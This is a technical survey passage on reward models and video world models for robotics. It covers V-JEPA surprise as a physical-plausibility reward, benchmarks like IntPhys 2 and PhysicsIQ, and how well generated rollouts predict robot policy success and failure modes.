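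**Failure data** can train a reward model to recognise particular mistakes. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated collisions, missed grasps and drops, and gave each example scores that fall after the mistake. Training without failures raised the average error in predicted progress from 0.081 to 0.131, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the comparison favours failure data because the test set contains the same kinds of failure. On a real robot, successes rose from 6 to 8 out of 10 trials on one task and from 4 to 7 out of 10 on another when the reward was added, which is too few trials to be sure of a gain. The simulated failures don't include handling the wrong object, so training on them might not prevent the drawer problem.

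Luo and colleagues address this problem by rendering each execution again with every object that the instruction does not name back in its starting position, then scoring the new frames. Opening the wrong drawer therefore no longer earns any reward. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The method requires a way to redraw the scene, which was available because they trained in simulation. It also cannot detect mishandling of the correct object.

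**Potential-based shaping** limits what a policy can gain from a faulty score. Krack and colleagues reward the change in the score $\phi$ between successive states, $\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$, where $\gamma$ slightly discounts later rewards. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum is

$$\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0),$$

so a policy gains nothing extra by passing through high-scoring states on the way. In theory, adding this term to a correct task reward leaves the best policy unchanged. The guarantee requires $\phi$ to depend on the full state, and an image may hide part of it. It also offers no protection if there is no correct task reward to add the term to.

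Using a reward less aggressively, such as to choose among a few finished executions, also helps because errors have far less opportunity to accumulate than they do over thousands of training updates. In Liang and colleagues' test, selecting by the best evaluators' final scores identified the most complete execution of a task at least three quarters of the time, compared with less than half for a random choice. RoboReward filtered finished executions well in that test, although it was the worst of the specialised evaluators at detecting lost progress.

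## Prediction error as a reward for physical plausibility

The reward models described so far learned from recordings of robots and people at work. A video world model can be used to score videos without any extra training. The score is surprise, the gap between the predicted and observed latents. If low surprise meant that a video obeyed the laws of physics, any trained world model could also serve as a reward for physical plausibility.

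### Two videos, one impossible

Developmental psychologists show infants two matched scenes, one of them impossible, and compare how long the infants look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this violation-of-expectation test to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. In one kind of pair, a ball rolls behind a screen in both scenes but reappears in only one.

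The test slides a window along each video. At each position $t$, the encoder $f$ receives $C$ frames of context and the predictor $p$ forecasts the latents of the next $M$ frames. A second encoder $g$ computes the latents of the frames that actually followed, and surprise is the difference:

$$S_t = \lVert p(f(V_{t:t+C})) - g(V_{t:t+C+M}) \rVert_1 .$$

The model gets a pair right if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so chance is 50%.

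V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys and 66% on GRASP, both simulated, and 62% on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes. Untrained networks scored near chance on IntPhys. Results varied by physical principle. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA scored 98% on whether an unsupported object falls off a platform, but did not significantly outperform untrained networks on collisions or on solid objects passing through each other. InfLevel is a partly unfair test because two of its three properties depend on an earlier clip that V-JEPA never receives.

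These scores depend on the videos being matched. In pairs that test whether objects persist, the violation raised average surprise by 0.008, from a base of about 0.56. The standard deviation among possible videos was 0.016, twice the size of that increase. Average surprise can therefore pick out the impossible member of a pair but is a poor guide to whether a single video is possible. Garrido and colleagues got better results on single videos by using the highest surprise in the clip instead of the average.

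### Harder tests

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido et al., 2025) is a more realistic test in which something always hides the critical event. Each scene has four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that is clear or has a brick on it, and either keeps going or changes course. Each motion is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model whose prediction error depends only on the type of motion will score 50%.

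| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| People | Not reported | 96.4% |

The model scores on IntPhys 2 are each the best of several settings. On a held-out set, V-JEPA 2 scored 56.4% and people 92.4%.

Latents can contain more information about plausibility than surprise reveals. In *Do Video Foundation Models Understand Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on labelled IntPhys 2 clips. They counted a scene as correct only if both possible clips ranked above both impossible ones, which random ranking would achieve in one scene out of six. With a probe that attends to the order of events, V-JEPA 2.1 got 67% of scenes right, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE each got 59%, and the generator LTX-Video got 47%. The test had only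 51 scenes, so V-JEPA 2.1's lead over VideoMAE is four scenes.

V-JEPA's scores also depended on the layer used. With an MLP probe, it scored at chance a quarter of the way through the network and 45% halfway through. On a second benchmark of closely matched video pairs, its score rose from 59% a quarter of the way through to 87% at the final layer.

Some of the IntPhys 2 result may not reflect physics. Shuffling the frames did not change the score of V-JEPA's attention probe, even though a ball's path makes no sense when the frames are out of order. On the second benchmark, shuffling cut the MLP probes' scores by 39% to 61%.

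### Steering the plausibility classification in VideoMAE

The steering experiment in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* also relied on a trained probe rather than on surprise. The probe reads the averaged latent $h$ at layer 5 of VideoMAE and computes the log-odds that a clip is impossible, $w^\top h + b$. Moving $h$ a distance $\alpha$ along the probe's own weights gives

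$$w^\top\!\left(h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}\right) + b = w^\top h + b + \alpha\lVert w\rVert .$$

Before the edit, the probe classified about 75% of the 72 test clips as impossible, although only half were. A positive push moved the remaining 25% to "impossible", and a negative push moved the 75% to "possible".

When the edit is at layer 5, this result follows from the equation, because a large enough push along any classifier's weights will change its output, whatever the weights encode. Edits at layers 6 to 11 have no effect because they come after layer 5, where the reading is taken. Only the edits at layers 0 to 4 are informative, since they still flipped the classification after passing through the layers in between. The experiment did not compare them with random pushes of the same size.

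The experiment thus shows that editing the latents can control a classification that was correct for about 70% of clips. It doesn't show whether the edits changed VideoMAE's representation of the scene, such as where a ball is or whether a wall is solid. Running VideoMAE's pixel decoder on the edited latents could show whether the ball now passes through the wall.

### From surprise to reward

Late in 2025, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the physics of video generation with VJEPA-2 reward signal*, won a competition on physical realism by using V-JEPA 2's surprise to improve a video generator. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models*, develop the method and call it WMReward. For a generated video $x$, the reward is the average similarity between the predicted and actual latents over a set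 of window positions $\mathcal K$:

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal K|}\sum_{k\in\mathcal K} \cos(\hat z_k, z_k).$$

(The published formula has $1-\cos$, which is the surprise, but the method treats a close match as a high reward.)

The simplest use is best-of-N selection, which generates $N$ videos and keeps the one with the highest reward. Gradient guidance intervenes during generation instead. At each guided step, the generator has a noisy video $x_t$ and an estimate $\hat x_0$ of the finished one. V-JEPA 2 is differentiable, so the method can calculate which small changes to $x_t$ would raise the reward, and it adds them to the generator's usual denoising direction:

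$$\nabla \log p^\star(x_t) \approx \nabla \log p(x_t) + \lambda \nabla r(\hat x_0(x_t)).$$

The main test was PhysicsIQ, which gives a generator three seconds of a filmed scene and compares its five-second continuation with the real one. The score combines pixel error with how well the two videos agree on where and when things move. These are the results for MAGI-1, a generator with 24 billion parameters:

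| Method | PhysicsIQ score | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 55.22 | 1× |
| Guidance alone | 55.02 | 5× |
| Best of 16 | 60.34 | 16× |
| Guidance and best of 16 | 62.00 | 79× |

Selection accounts for most of the gain. Guidance alone had no effect, but it added 1.7 points when combined with selection. This addition increases the time for each final video from about 70 minutes to almost six hours on eight GPUs if the candidates run one after another. Yuan and colleagues note that the estimate $\hat x_0$ is blurry early in generation, which could make the reward unreliable at that stage.

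The ablations suggest that V-JEPA 2's latents matter to the result. Selecting by VideoMAE's pixel error or by a vision-language model's answers lowered the MAGI-1 score slightly. Selecting with V-JEPA 2 beat ordinary generation in all ten combinations of model size and window settings, scoring between 57.1 and 60.8. The motion in the selected videos also overlapped more with the real motion in space and time (0.324, up from 0.279). A frozen video would have no such overlap, so selection was not simply favoring the stillest candidates here.

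Human preferences moved in the same direction, but less clearly. Among raters who had a preference, 54.9% found the guided and selected MAGI-1 videos more physically plausible on PhysicsIQ, and 59.3% did on VideoPhy, which tests video generation from text. The PhysicsIQ figure comes from 198 annotations and could be due to chance. Counting each tie as half a win should pull these shares towards 50%, but the reported shares rise to 58.7% and 69.6%, probably because the two sets of figures were pooled differently.

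### Lawful surprises and unsurprising violations

*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) states the assumption behind using surprise to measure physical understanding, which is that plausible videos should be less surprising if the model's predictions capture real physical principles. But a model that makes only one prediction would find some lawful events surprising even if it knew physics perfectly. Suppose a ball rolling towards a ledge stops short 19 times out of 20 and falls once, for reasons the video doesn't show. V-JEPA is trained to minimise absolute error, so its best prediction is that the ball stops. Its surprise would then be zero when the ball stops and high when it falls, although both outcomes obey physics. Garrido and colleagues found a simple case of this, where an object entering the frame caused a spike in surprise, and they adjusted their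 IntPhys score to filter out such spikes.

The reverse error also occurs. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each case, they rendered one video in which the ball stops at platform height and another in which it keeps falling. They gave V-JEPA 2 the first 12 frames of each video and measured its surprise on the other 36.

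| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling | Higher average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible | Ball stops |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible | Ball stops |

Stopping was more surprising in both settings. Used as a reward, this score would favour a ball that passes through a solid platform over one that lands on it. A fixed threshold, chosen on separate scenes, wrongly flagged 69% of the physically possible videos as impossible, including every ordinary landing. The experiment covers one kind of event in simple rendered scenes, but it shows that an unsurprising video is not necessarily physically correct.

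Prediction error also depends on appearance. In a test on V-JEPA 2 with videos of physical interactions, darkening a whole clip or shifting its colours lowered the error, though neither change makes the physics more accurate. A generator rewarded for low error might learn to make darker videos.

In small action-conditioned models too, a high prediction error doesn't necessarily indicate a physical violation. For DINO-WM on Push-T, Hristov and colleagues found that a colour change raised the error 16 times as much as a wrong action did, even though they had matched the two for pixel change. Maes and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's surprise rises when an object teleports, and *No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports errors 10 to 1,000 times the normal level after swapping in an action or outcome from another clip, but neither result rules out other causes of high error.

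A common worry is that videos in which nothing happens are the easiest to predict, but the evidence is mixed. Hristov and colleagues replaced clips with a single repeated frame, and the error usually went up. But their scoring method gave the encoder the whole clip before prediction, and a perfectly frozen frame is unlike natural video, so a generated scene with very little movement could still score well.

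Averaging surprise over the whole frame adds another problem, because a correct verdict can come from the wrong part of the scene. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when each violation becomes visible and compared surprise there with surprise over the full frame. For a V-JEPA model partway through training on video from infants' head cameras, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. The full-frame measure was right on 66 pairs, but surprise in the marked region gave the opposite verdict on 19 of them. By the end of training, agreement had risen to 89%, so the problem was much smaller.

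### PhysForce

*PhysForce* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to block several of these shortcuts. Its generator, based on Wan 2.2, takes an image and a force, such as a push at one point or a wind, and produces a video of the response. It first learns from about 27,000 simulated examples. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it, using V-JEPA 2.1's prediction error on videos generated from 100 real scenes with no applied force.

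The reward counts prediction errors mainly where the scene is changing. A separate network, trained in the first stage, estimates how strongly each region responds, which gives each latent token $i$ a weight $w_i$. If $D$ is the number of entries in a token's latent, the reward is

$$R = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \lVert \hat h_i - h_i\rVert_1}{D\sum_i w_i}.$$

A still background has little weight, so it cannot hide a bad prediction for the moving object. Before the reward is applied, a gate rejects videos that flicker, look degraded, or have less than 60% or more than 150% of the motion the generator produced before reinforcement learning. The generator makes a group of six videos per scene, and training skips the group if fewer than two pass. Training skipped about 40% of groups.

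Xu and colleagues removed the safeguards one at a time. The first two measures below come from unfamiliar scenes, and the third comes from familiar kinds of scenes with a known outcome.

| Version | Agreement with force direction | Motion (pixels per frame) | Overlap with true motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.625 | 2.063 | 0.275 |
| No region weights | 0.592 | 1.540 | 0.283 |
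| No gate | 0.621 | 2.205 | 0.273 |
| Both safeguards | 0.782 | 2.488 | 0.332 |

When either safeguard was removed, training on surprise was barely better than not using it, and sometimes worse. Removing the region weights also reduced motion by a quarter, as expected if predictable backgrounds dominated the reward.

The gate clearly helped, but the reason is less certain. Xu and colleagues say that it stops static and degraded videos from receiving high rewards, but motion increased slightly without it. The ungated version also ended with a lower reward than the full one. If it had been exploiting the reward, it should have produced poor videos with a high reward. The gate may instead have helped by removing noisy examples from training.

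Xu and colleagues reject the objection that V-JEPA's error only measures smoothness. They argue that its latents capture how objects move and interact, so even visually smooth motion can earn a low reward if it departs from the dynamics learned from real video. They also cite the PhysicsIQ gains, which pixel error and vision-language models did not match. Those gains suggest that the error reflects more than smoothness. But testing their argument requires comparing smooth, impossible motion with abrupt, physically possible motion, and in the platform experiment V-JEPA 2 favoured the smooth fall through a solid object. That experiment used an earlier model and no region weights, so the PhysForce reward might do better. The PhysForce generator still makes related mistakes, however. In one published failure, a ball starts rolling before another ball has touched it.

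### Plausible failures

A physically plausible video can still fail to follow its prompt. When Yuan and colleagues applied guidance and selection to MAGI-1 with text prompts, the share of videos that an automatic rater judged physically consistent rose from 25.0% to 33.1%, but the share that followed the prompt fell from 54.4% to 44.8%. V-JEPA 2 doesn't receive the prompt, so a candidate that omits a difficult event can score higher because it is easier to predict. Human raters saw almost no difference in how well the videos matched their prompts, so the true decline may be smaller.

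Surprise doesn't measure whether a robot completed its task, because its formula contains no goal. A dropped cup falls as physics requires, and a Push-T episode in which the agent never touches the block is also physically plausible. Giving the model the robot's actions doesn't change this. Surprise then measures how well the model predicted the result of those actions, so a missed grasp that the model predicted correctly has low surprise.

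## Predicted rollouts as a test of robot policies

A correct forecast of a missed grasp would be valuable for testing a robot policy, though it is no help as a reward. Engineers could run the policy inside the world model and count the policy's failures without using a robot. This works only if the forecasts stay accurate over many steps, for whatever actions the policy chooses. Some researchers check the predicted latents directly, while others check the video that a generator renders.

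### Two conditions for a faithful model

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define what it means for a latent model to be faithful to its environment. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that really follows state $s$ after action $a$, let $\hat f$ be the model's predictor, and let $r(s)$ be the latent for state $s$. The model is faithful if it meets two conditions:

1. **Consistent dynamics.** Predicting from the current latent gives the same result as carrying out the action and encoding what follows: $\hat f(r(s),a) = r(f(s,a))$ for every state and action.
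2. **Sufficient state.** No two different states share a latent.

Without the second condition, a collapsed encoder would qualify.

Latent rollout consistency, or LRC, tests the first condition. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider encode the start of a recorded episode and roll the predictor forward through the recorded actions without showing it any further frames. They then compare the latent it reaches after $H$ steps, $\hat z_H$, with the latent $z_H$ that the encoder computes from the real observations:

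$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H).$$

The score is the average R² across the entries of the latent, weighted by each entry's variance. Each R² is calculated over 1,000 test episodes. A faithful model scores 100% at every horizon.

Because of this weighting, LRC can be high even when the model makes a serious error. If the entries that encode a small block account for 2% of the latent's variance, a model that always predicts the average for those entries and predicts the rest perfectly still scores 98%. LRC also can't detect variables that the encoder has left out, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider test the second condition separately with probes.

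Three deliberately faulty models of CartPole show why probes are not enough. Each uses the real simulator in place of the learned predictor, with increasing noise added to either the simulator's transitions or the encoder. The noisy-transition test described earlier is the first row of the table.

| Latent | Source of noise | Linear probe | MLP probe | LRC | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
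| True state | Transitions | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Nonlinear function of the state | Transitions | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Estimate of the state | Encoder | High | High | Collapses | Can stay high |

The last row shows that a low LRC does not always harm control. Small encoding errors grow over a long rollout, but replanning probably limits their effect.

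### High rewards from inaccurate rollouts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on CartPole, Reacher and Pendulum, a version of the pole task without the cart. They trained each model on the true state and on images, four times each. In most cases, MLP probes for position had 0% to 7% of the error of a probe trained on shuffled targets. Probes for velocity had 3% to 22%, and their error was much higher for models trained on images than for those trained on the state.

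Encoders that process several frames together can represent motion, as V-JEPA 2 does, but the image versions of TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel used only three frames. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reduced the input to one frame, velocity errors on CartPole rose to about 130%. Supplying the true velocities alongside three frames raised TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps from 29.6% to 80.8%, but supplying velocities did not help DreamerV3.

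Reward did not track rollout accuracy. On CartPole, a version of TD-MPC2 that received a single frame and the true velocities earned a reward of 865, and a version that received the full state earned 878. Their LRCs after 30 steps, however, were 5.0% and 83.4%, respectively. DreamerV3 also solved tasks despite inaccurate rollouts. TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 both train a controller on reward alongside the predictor, so the controller may learn to compensate for bad predictions.

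LeWorldModel has no such controller, so its planner depends entirely on the predictions. Trained on images, it had an LRC of 96.7% after 10 steps on CartPole but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when trained on the state. Swinging the pole up takes coordinated actions over more than 30 steps, so short-range accuracy was not enough. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scored each plan by the physical state that a probe decoded from the predicted latents, because this earned more reward than scoring by distance to a goal latent. The low reward therefore was not caused by using latent distance to score plans.

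These tasks are simple and deterministic, and Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present them as counterexamples, not as a survey of world models. But the counterexamples show that a high reward is weak evidence that a model would be suitable for testing other policies, because a new policy would face the inaccurate predictions without having learned to work around them.

### Running a policy in generated video

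Most robot policies take camera images as input, so researchers usually test them in a video generator that has learned to respond to robot actions. The test runs as a loop:

1. The policy receives a starting image and an instruction, and chooses a short sequence of actions.
2. The generator predicts the frames that would follow.
3. The policy receives those frames and chooses its next actions, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends.
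4. A person or a vision-language model watches the video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Researchers then compare the share of predicted rollouts that succeed with the policy's success rate on a real robot or in a conventional simulator. A world model used this way is called a policy evaluator.

This procedure tests the rendered frames and the judge as well as the latents. A generator could represent a cup's position correctly but render the cup in the wrong place, and the policy would act on that wrong position. Linear probes can recover object position from Wan 2.2, but the objects in its videos still stray far from their correct paths.

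Errors also build up as the loop repeats. A generator normally learns to continue real frames, but in a long rollout it has to continue its own. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik et al., 2026) shows a bowl losing its shape within seconds for this reason. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) chained 20 to 30 generated segments into each complete episode. Over 40 seconds, the squared pixel error of one general-purpose generator, SVD, grew roughly fivefold. Adding a memory that keeps the first frame and a summary of later ones to a version of Wan, another generator, reduced its error throughout.

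A generator can also receive the robot's actions but barely use them. Ma and colleagues scored how closely the generated arm followed its recorded path (higher is better). A generator with no action input scored 0.158. Feeding in the actions through attention layers, as is done with text prompts, raised the score only to 0.162, while drawing them as maps aligned with the image raised it to 0.353. If the actions don't affect the generated videos, the videos can't be used to tell a good policy from a bad one, however convincing they look.

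The judge adds errors of its own. Ma and colleagues had people score generated episodes on a four-level scale, then trained a vision-language model to do the same:

| Score | Outcome matches the real robot's | Video quality |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | High |
| 2 | Yes | Low |
| 1 | No | High |
| 0 | No | Low |

On more than 5,000 videos, the model gave the same score as people 87.8% of the time and came within one level 99.2% of the time. The second figure may overstate how well the model judges outcomes, because scores of 1 and 2 are only one level apart but differ on whether the generator got the outcome right.

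### Agreement on success rates

*DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports the strongest favourable result. Robot recordings mostly show successes, so a generator trained on them may show an object rising with a gripper that missed it. Li and colleagues altered the end points of recorded movements so that some grasps should fail, generated videos of the results, and used a reward model trained on human labels of visible defects to improve the generator. On 160 altered movements, the share of videos with implausible interactions fell from 48.1% to 6.3%. The arm already followed the altered movements closely in the original generator's videos, so accurate arm motion does not guarantee that objects respond correctly.

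Li and colleagues then ran four policies on three two-armed tasks in RoboTwin 2.0, a robot simulator: hammering a block, handing a block from one arm to the other, and placing a pair of shoes. Each policy attempted each task ten times with ordinary textures and ten times with randomised ones, which gave 24 success rates from 240 episodes. DreamTrue predicted the video for each episode, and people judged the outcome without knowing which model had made the video. The average error in success rate was 7.1 percentage points for DreamTrue and 12.9 for Ctrl-World, an earlier robot video model. Of the 144 episodes that failed in the simulator, DreamTrue showed 12 as successes and Ctrl-World showed 26.

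Li and colleagues recorded each policy's complete sequence of actions in the simulator and replayed it through the generator. This tests whether the generator predicts the results of given actions, but the policy never responds to the generated frames, so a wrong frame cannot change its later actions. DreamTrue might also do worse in an unfamiliar environment, because it was trained on RoboTwin recordings.

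Ma and colleagues tested robot policies in closed loop with their world model, GigaWorld-1. On four real-robot tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, its success rates tracked the real ones more closely than those of competition entries, which often overestimated success. The comparison is across whole tasks and their component steps, so it is better evidence that the model can predict which tasks are difficult than that it can rank policies. The 14.9% gain that the paper reports over a strong open model is an average of six video measures, such as image quality and the accuracy of the arm's path, and does not measure how well predicted and real policy results agree.

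Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a larger closed-loop test in *WorldFailBench*. They ran each of five policies for 50 simulator episodes on each of 20 RoboTwin tasks, and repeated the episodes in seven world models. They also ran the simulator a second time to see how much results vary by chance.

| Test | Evaluator | Policies and tasks | Correlation with simulator success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
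| Replayed actions (Li and colleagues) | DreamTrue | 4 policies, 3 tasks, 2 texture settings | 0.96 |
| Replayed actions (Li and colleagues) | Ctrl-World | Same | 0.86 |
| Closed loop (Zhang and colleagues) | DW05, the best of seven | 5 policies, 20 tasks | 0.60 |
| Closed loop (Zhang and colleagues) | Ctrl-World | Same | 0.17 |
| Closed loop (Zhang and colleagues) | Simulator, second run | Same | 0.94 |

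Ctrl-World's correlation is 0.86 in one test and 0.17 in the other. The tests use different tasks and policies, and possibly different versions of Ctrl-World, but they also calculate the correlation differently. Li and colleagues pool all 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, so a model can score well by predicting which tasks are hard. Suppose four policies succeed 85% to 95% of the time on an easy task and 5% to 15% of the time on a hard one. A model that predicted 90% and 10% for every policy would have a pooled correlation above 0.99 but could not rank the policies. Zhang and colleagues calculate the correlation across policies within each task and then average over tasks, which is closer to what someone choosing between policies needs.

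The other six models in the closed-loop test had correlations between −0.31 and 0.26. Correlations across only five policies are noisy, and three of the five are the same policy trained on different amounts of data. But the simulator's second run had the same limitations and still reached 0.94, so chance explains little of the six models' low correlations.

### How and where policies fail

An evaluator could estimate the success rate accurately and still show the wrong failures. If a policy drops a cloth but the generated video shows it reaching for the basket instead of the cloth, an engineer might try to fix the policy's choice of target when the problem is its grip.

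Zhang and colleagues had two experts label each failed episode as a planning failure, such as choosing the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one. For each policy, they compared the share of all episodes with each kind of failure in the simulator and in the world model. The average error on RoboTwin ranged from 15.9 percentage points for DW05 to 33.5 for Cosmos-Predict-2.5. A second run of the simulator differed from the first by 6.1 points.

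Part of this error may come from misjudging how often a policy fails rather than from confusing one kind of failure with another. Suppose planning failures occur in 10% of simulator episodes and execution failures in 20%. A world model that predicted both at twice those rates would get their proportions exactly right and still have an error of 15 points, about the same as the best model's. The correlations across policies are harder to explain this way. DW05's correlation was 0.46 for planning failures and 0.35 for execution failures. A2World's was 0.35 for planning failures but −0.09 for execution failures, so a model can be somewhat informative about one kind of failure and useless for another.

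The experts also marked the step at which each attempt failed, such as grasping or placing an object, and agreement on this step was weaker still. Across policies, the correlation between the simulator and the world models ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the simulator's second run. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator episodes and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's videos, these figures were 6% and 46%. For all five policies, the main failure was in grasping in the simulator but in placing in DreamDojo's videos.

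Errors in failure type were smaller on a real humanoid robot, ranging from 9.2 to 23.6 points across six models. This test covered only two tasks, with four versions of a policy for each. A2World's correlation for failure types was 0.51 on sweeping up trash, the highest of the six models, and −0.21 on collecting clothes. With so few policies, neither correlation is precise, but there is no sign that a model that is accurate on one task will be accurate on another.

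### Small changes that cause failure

Engineers also want to know how much a scene can change before a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues looked for this limit by changing the position, angle or size of one object in steps. They selected 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions on RoboTwin where the policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 points. They then measured these rates again with new random seeds, so that chance results in the selection runs would not exaggerate the differences.

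The seven world models understated the size of the change in policy success in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%. They often got its direction wrong too. The best model for each type of variation identified the less reliable condition 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for angle and 75.8% for size. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut a policy's success in the simulator from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

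The 95.2% figure does not show that the models are insensitive to every change in a scene. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs where the simulator's success rate changes sharply. A world model with an equally sharp boundary 4 cm further along could show no change within the chosen pair and so count as understating the effect. Misplacing the boundary is still a serious error for someone deciding where a robot can work safely, but it needs a different correction from not responding to the change at all.

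On LIBERO's single-arm tasks, six models each identified the less reliable condition at most 17.5% of the time. The scoring counts equal predicted success rates as wrong, and some models predicted failure everywhere. When a book's angle changed from 40 to 50 degrees, a policy's success in the simulator fell from 100% to 70%, while three models predicted 0% at both angles. These models can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

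### Similar-looking video, worse motion

Choosing the generator whose videos look best may not avoid these errors. Jain and Wu used 100 simulated falls and collisions to test eight generators. They gave each generator the first frame and a short description of the motion, then compared its continuation with the simulator's. The experiment didn't involve a robot policy, so it tests how well the generators predict motion, not whether they can be used to evaluate policies.

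The measure of visual similarity was SSIM, which compares patterns of brightness and contrast across the frame and equals 1 for identical images. The measure of motion error was the typical error in each object's estimated 3D path, divided by the average distance the moving objects travel from start to finish.

| Generator | SSIM (higher is better) | 3D path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
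| Wan 2.2 | 0.925 | 2.64 |
| Kling 3.0 | 0.912 | 2.76 |
| Cosmos 2.5 | 0.909 | 2.84 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | 0.902 | 2.63 |
| Grok Imagine | 0.901 | 2.30 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.879 | 2.47 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.735 | 2.02 |
| Seedance 2.0 Fast | 0.722 | 1.98 |

The generators whose frames looked most like the reference tended to have the least accurate motion. The correlation between SSIM and path error was 0.89, although the two Seedance models account for much of it. Among the other six, the correlation was about 0.49, which is weak evidence with so few models. The difference between Seedance and the other six is better supported, since Seedance 2.0 Fast had a lower path error than each of them on at least 65% of scenes, but a lower SSIM on at least 91%.

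SSIM can miss errors in a small moving object, as can surprise averaged over a whole frame. Jain and Wu's training on simulated videos made the object paths in Wan's output more accurate but hardly changed SSIM.

Even the lowest path error is about twice the distance the objects travelled. With exact position estimates, a video in which nothing moved would usually have an error no larger than that distance. Some of the measured error probably comes from estimating depth from the generated video, so the comparison between generators is more reliable than the absolute values.

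Among entries to a public competition, Ma and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.78 between measures of visual fidelity and the four-level score that people gave to generated episodes. This conflicts less with the previous finding than it seems to, because the score rewards good video whether or not the outcome is right, which builds in part of the correlation. Measures of background and texture stability had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42 with the same score, because a completely static video does well on both even though it shows none of the robot's actions.

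### Ranking policies and certifying one

An evaluator can rank two policies correctly but estimate their failure rates badly. The ranking is enough for a team choosing between the two, but a team deciding whether to deploy a policy needs to know how often it will fail.

Let $s$ be a policy's true success rate. Let $\alpha$ be the share of real failures that the generated test marks as successes, and $\beta$ the share of real successes that it marks as failures. The predicted success rate is then

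$$\hat s = (1-\beta)s + \alpha(1-s) = \alpha + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,s .$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, a better policy always gets a higher predicted rate, so the policies are ranked correctly even if every predicted rate is wrong.

DreamTrue showed 12 of 144 failures as successes and 11 of 96 successes as failures, so $\alpha$ is about 8% and $\beta$ about 11%. These errors nearly cancelled in that test, so the average predicted success rate was only 0.4 percentage points too high. They would not cancel for a very good or very bad policy. With the same error rates, a policy that succeeds 95% of the time would appear to succeed 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 5% of the time would appear to succeed 12% of the time. For the good policy, about 70% of the failures in the generated videos would be successes in reality.

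Ranking can also fail when policies fail in different ways and the generator's error rate differs between them. Suppose policy A succeeds half the time and fails by missing its grasp, and the generator turns 40% of those misses into successful lifts. Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and fails by choosing the wrong object, which the generator shows correctly. Policy A would then appear to succeed 70% of the time and rank above policy B.

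Running more generated episodes makes $\hat s$ more precise but doesn't change the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$. An engineer who knew both rates could solve the equation for $s$, but rates measured on other policies may not apply to a new policy that fails in new ways. Measuring them for the new policy requires trials in the reference environment. Certifying that policy directly, with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time, requires 59 real trials with no failures.
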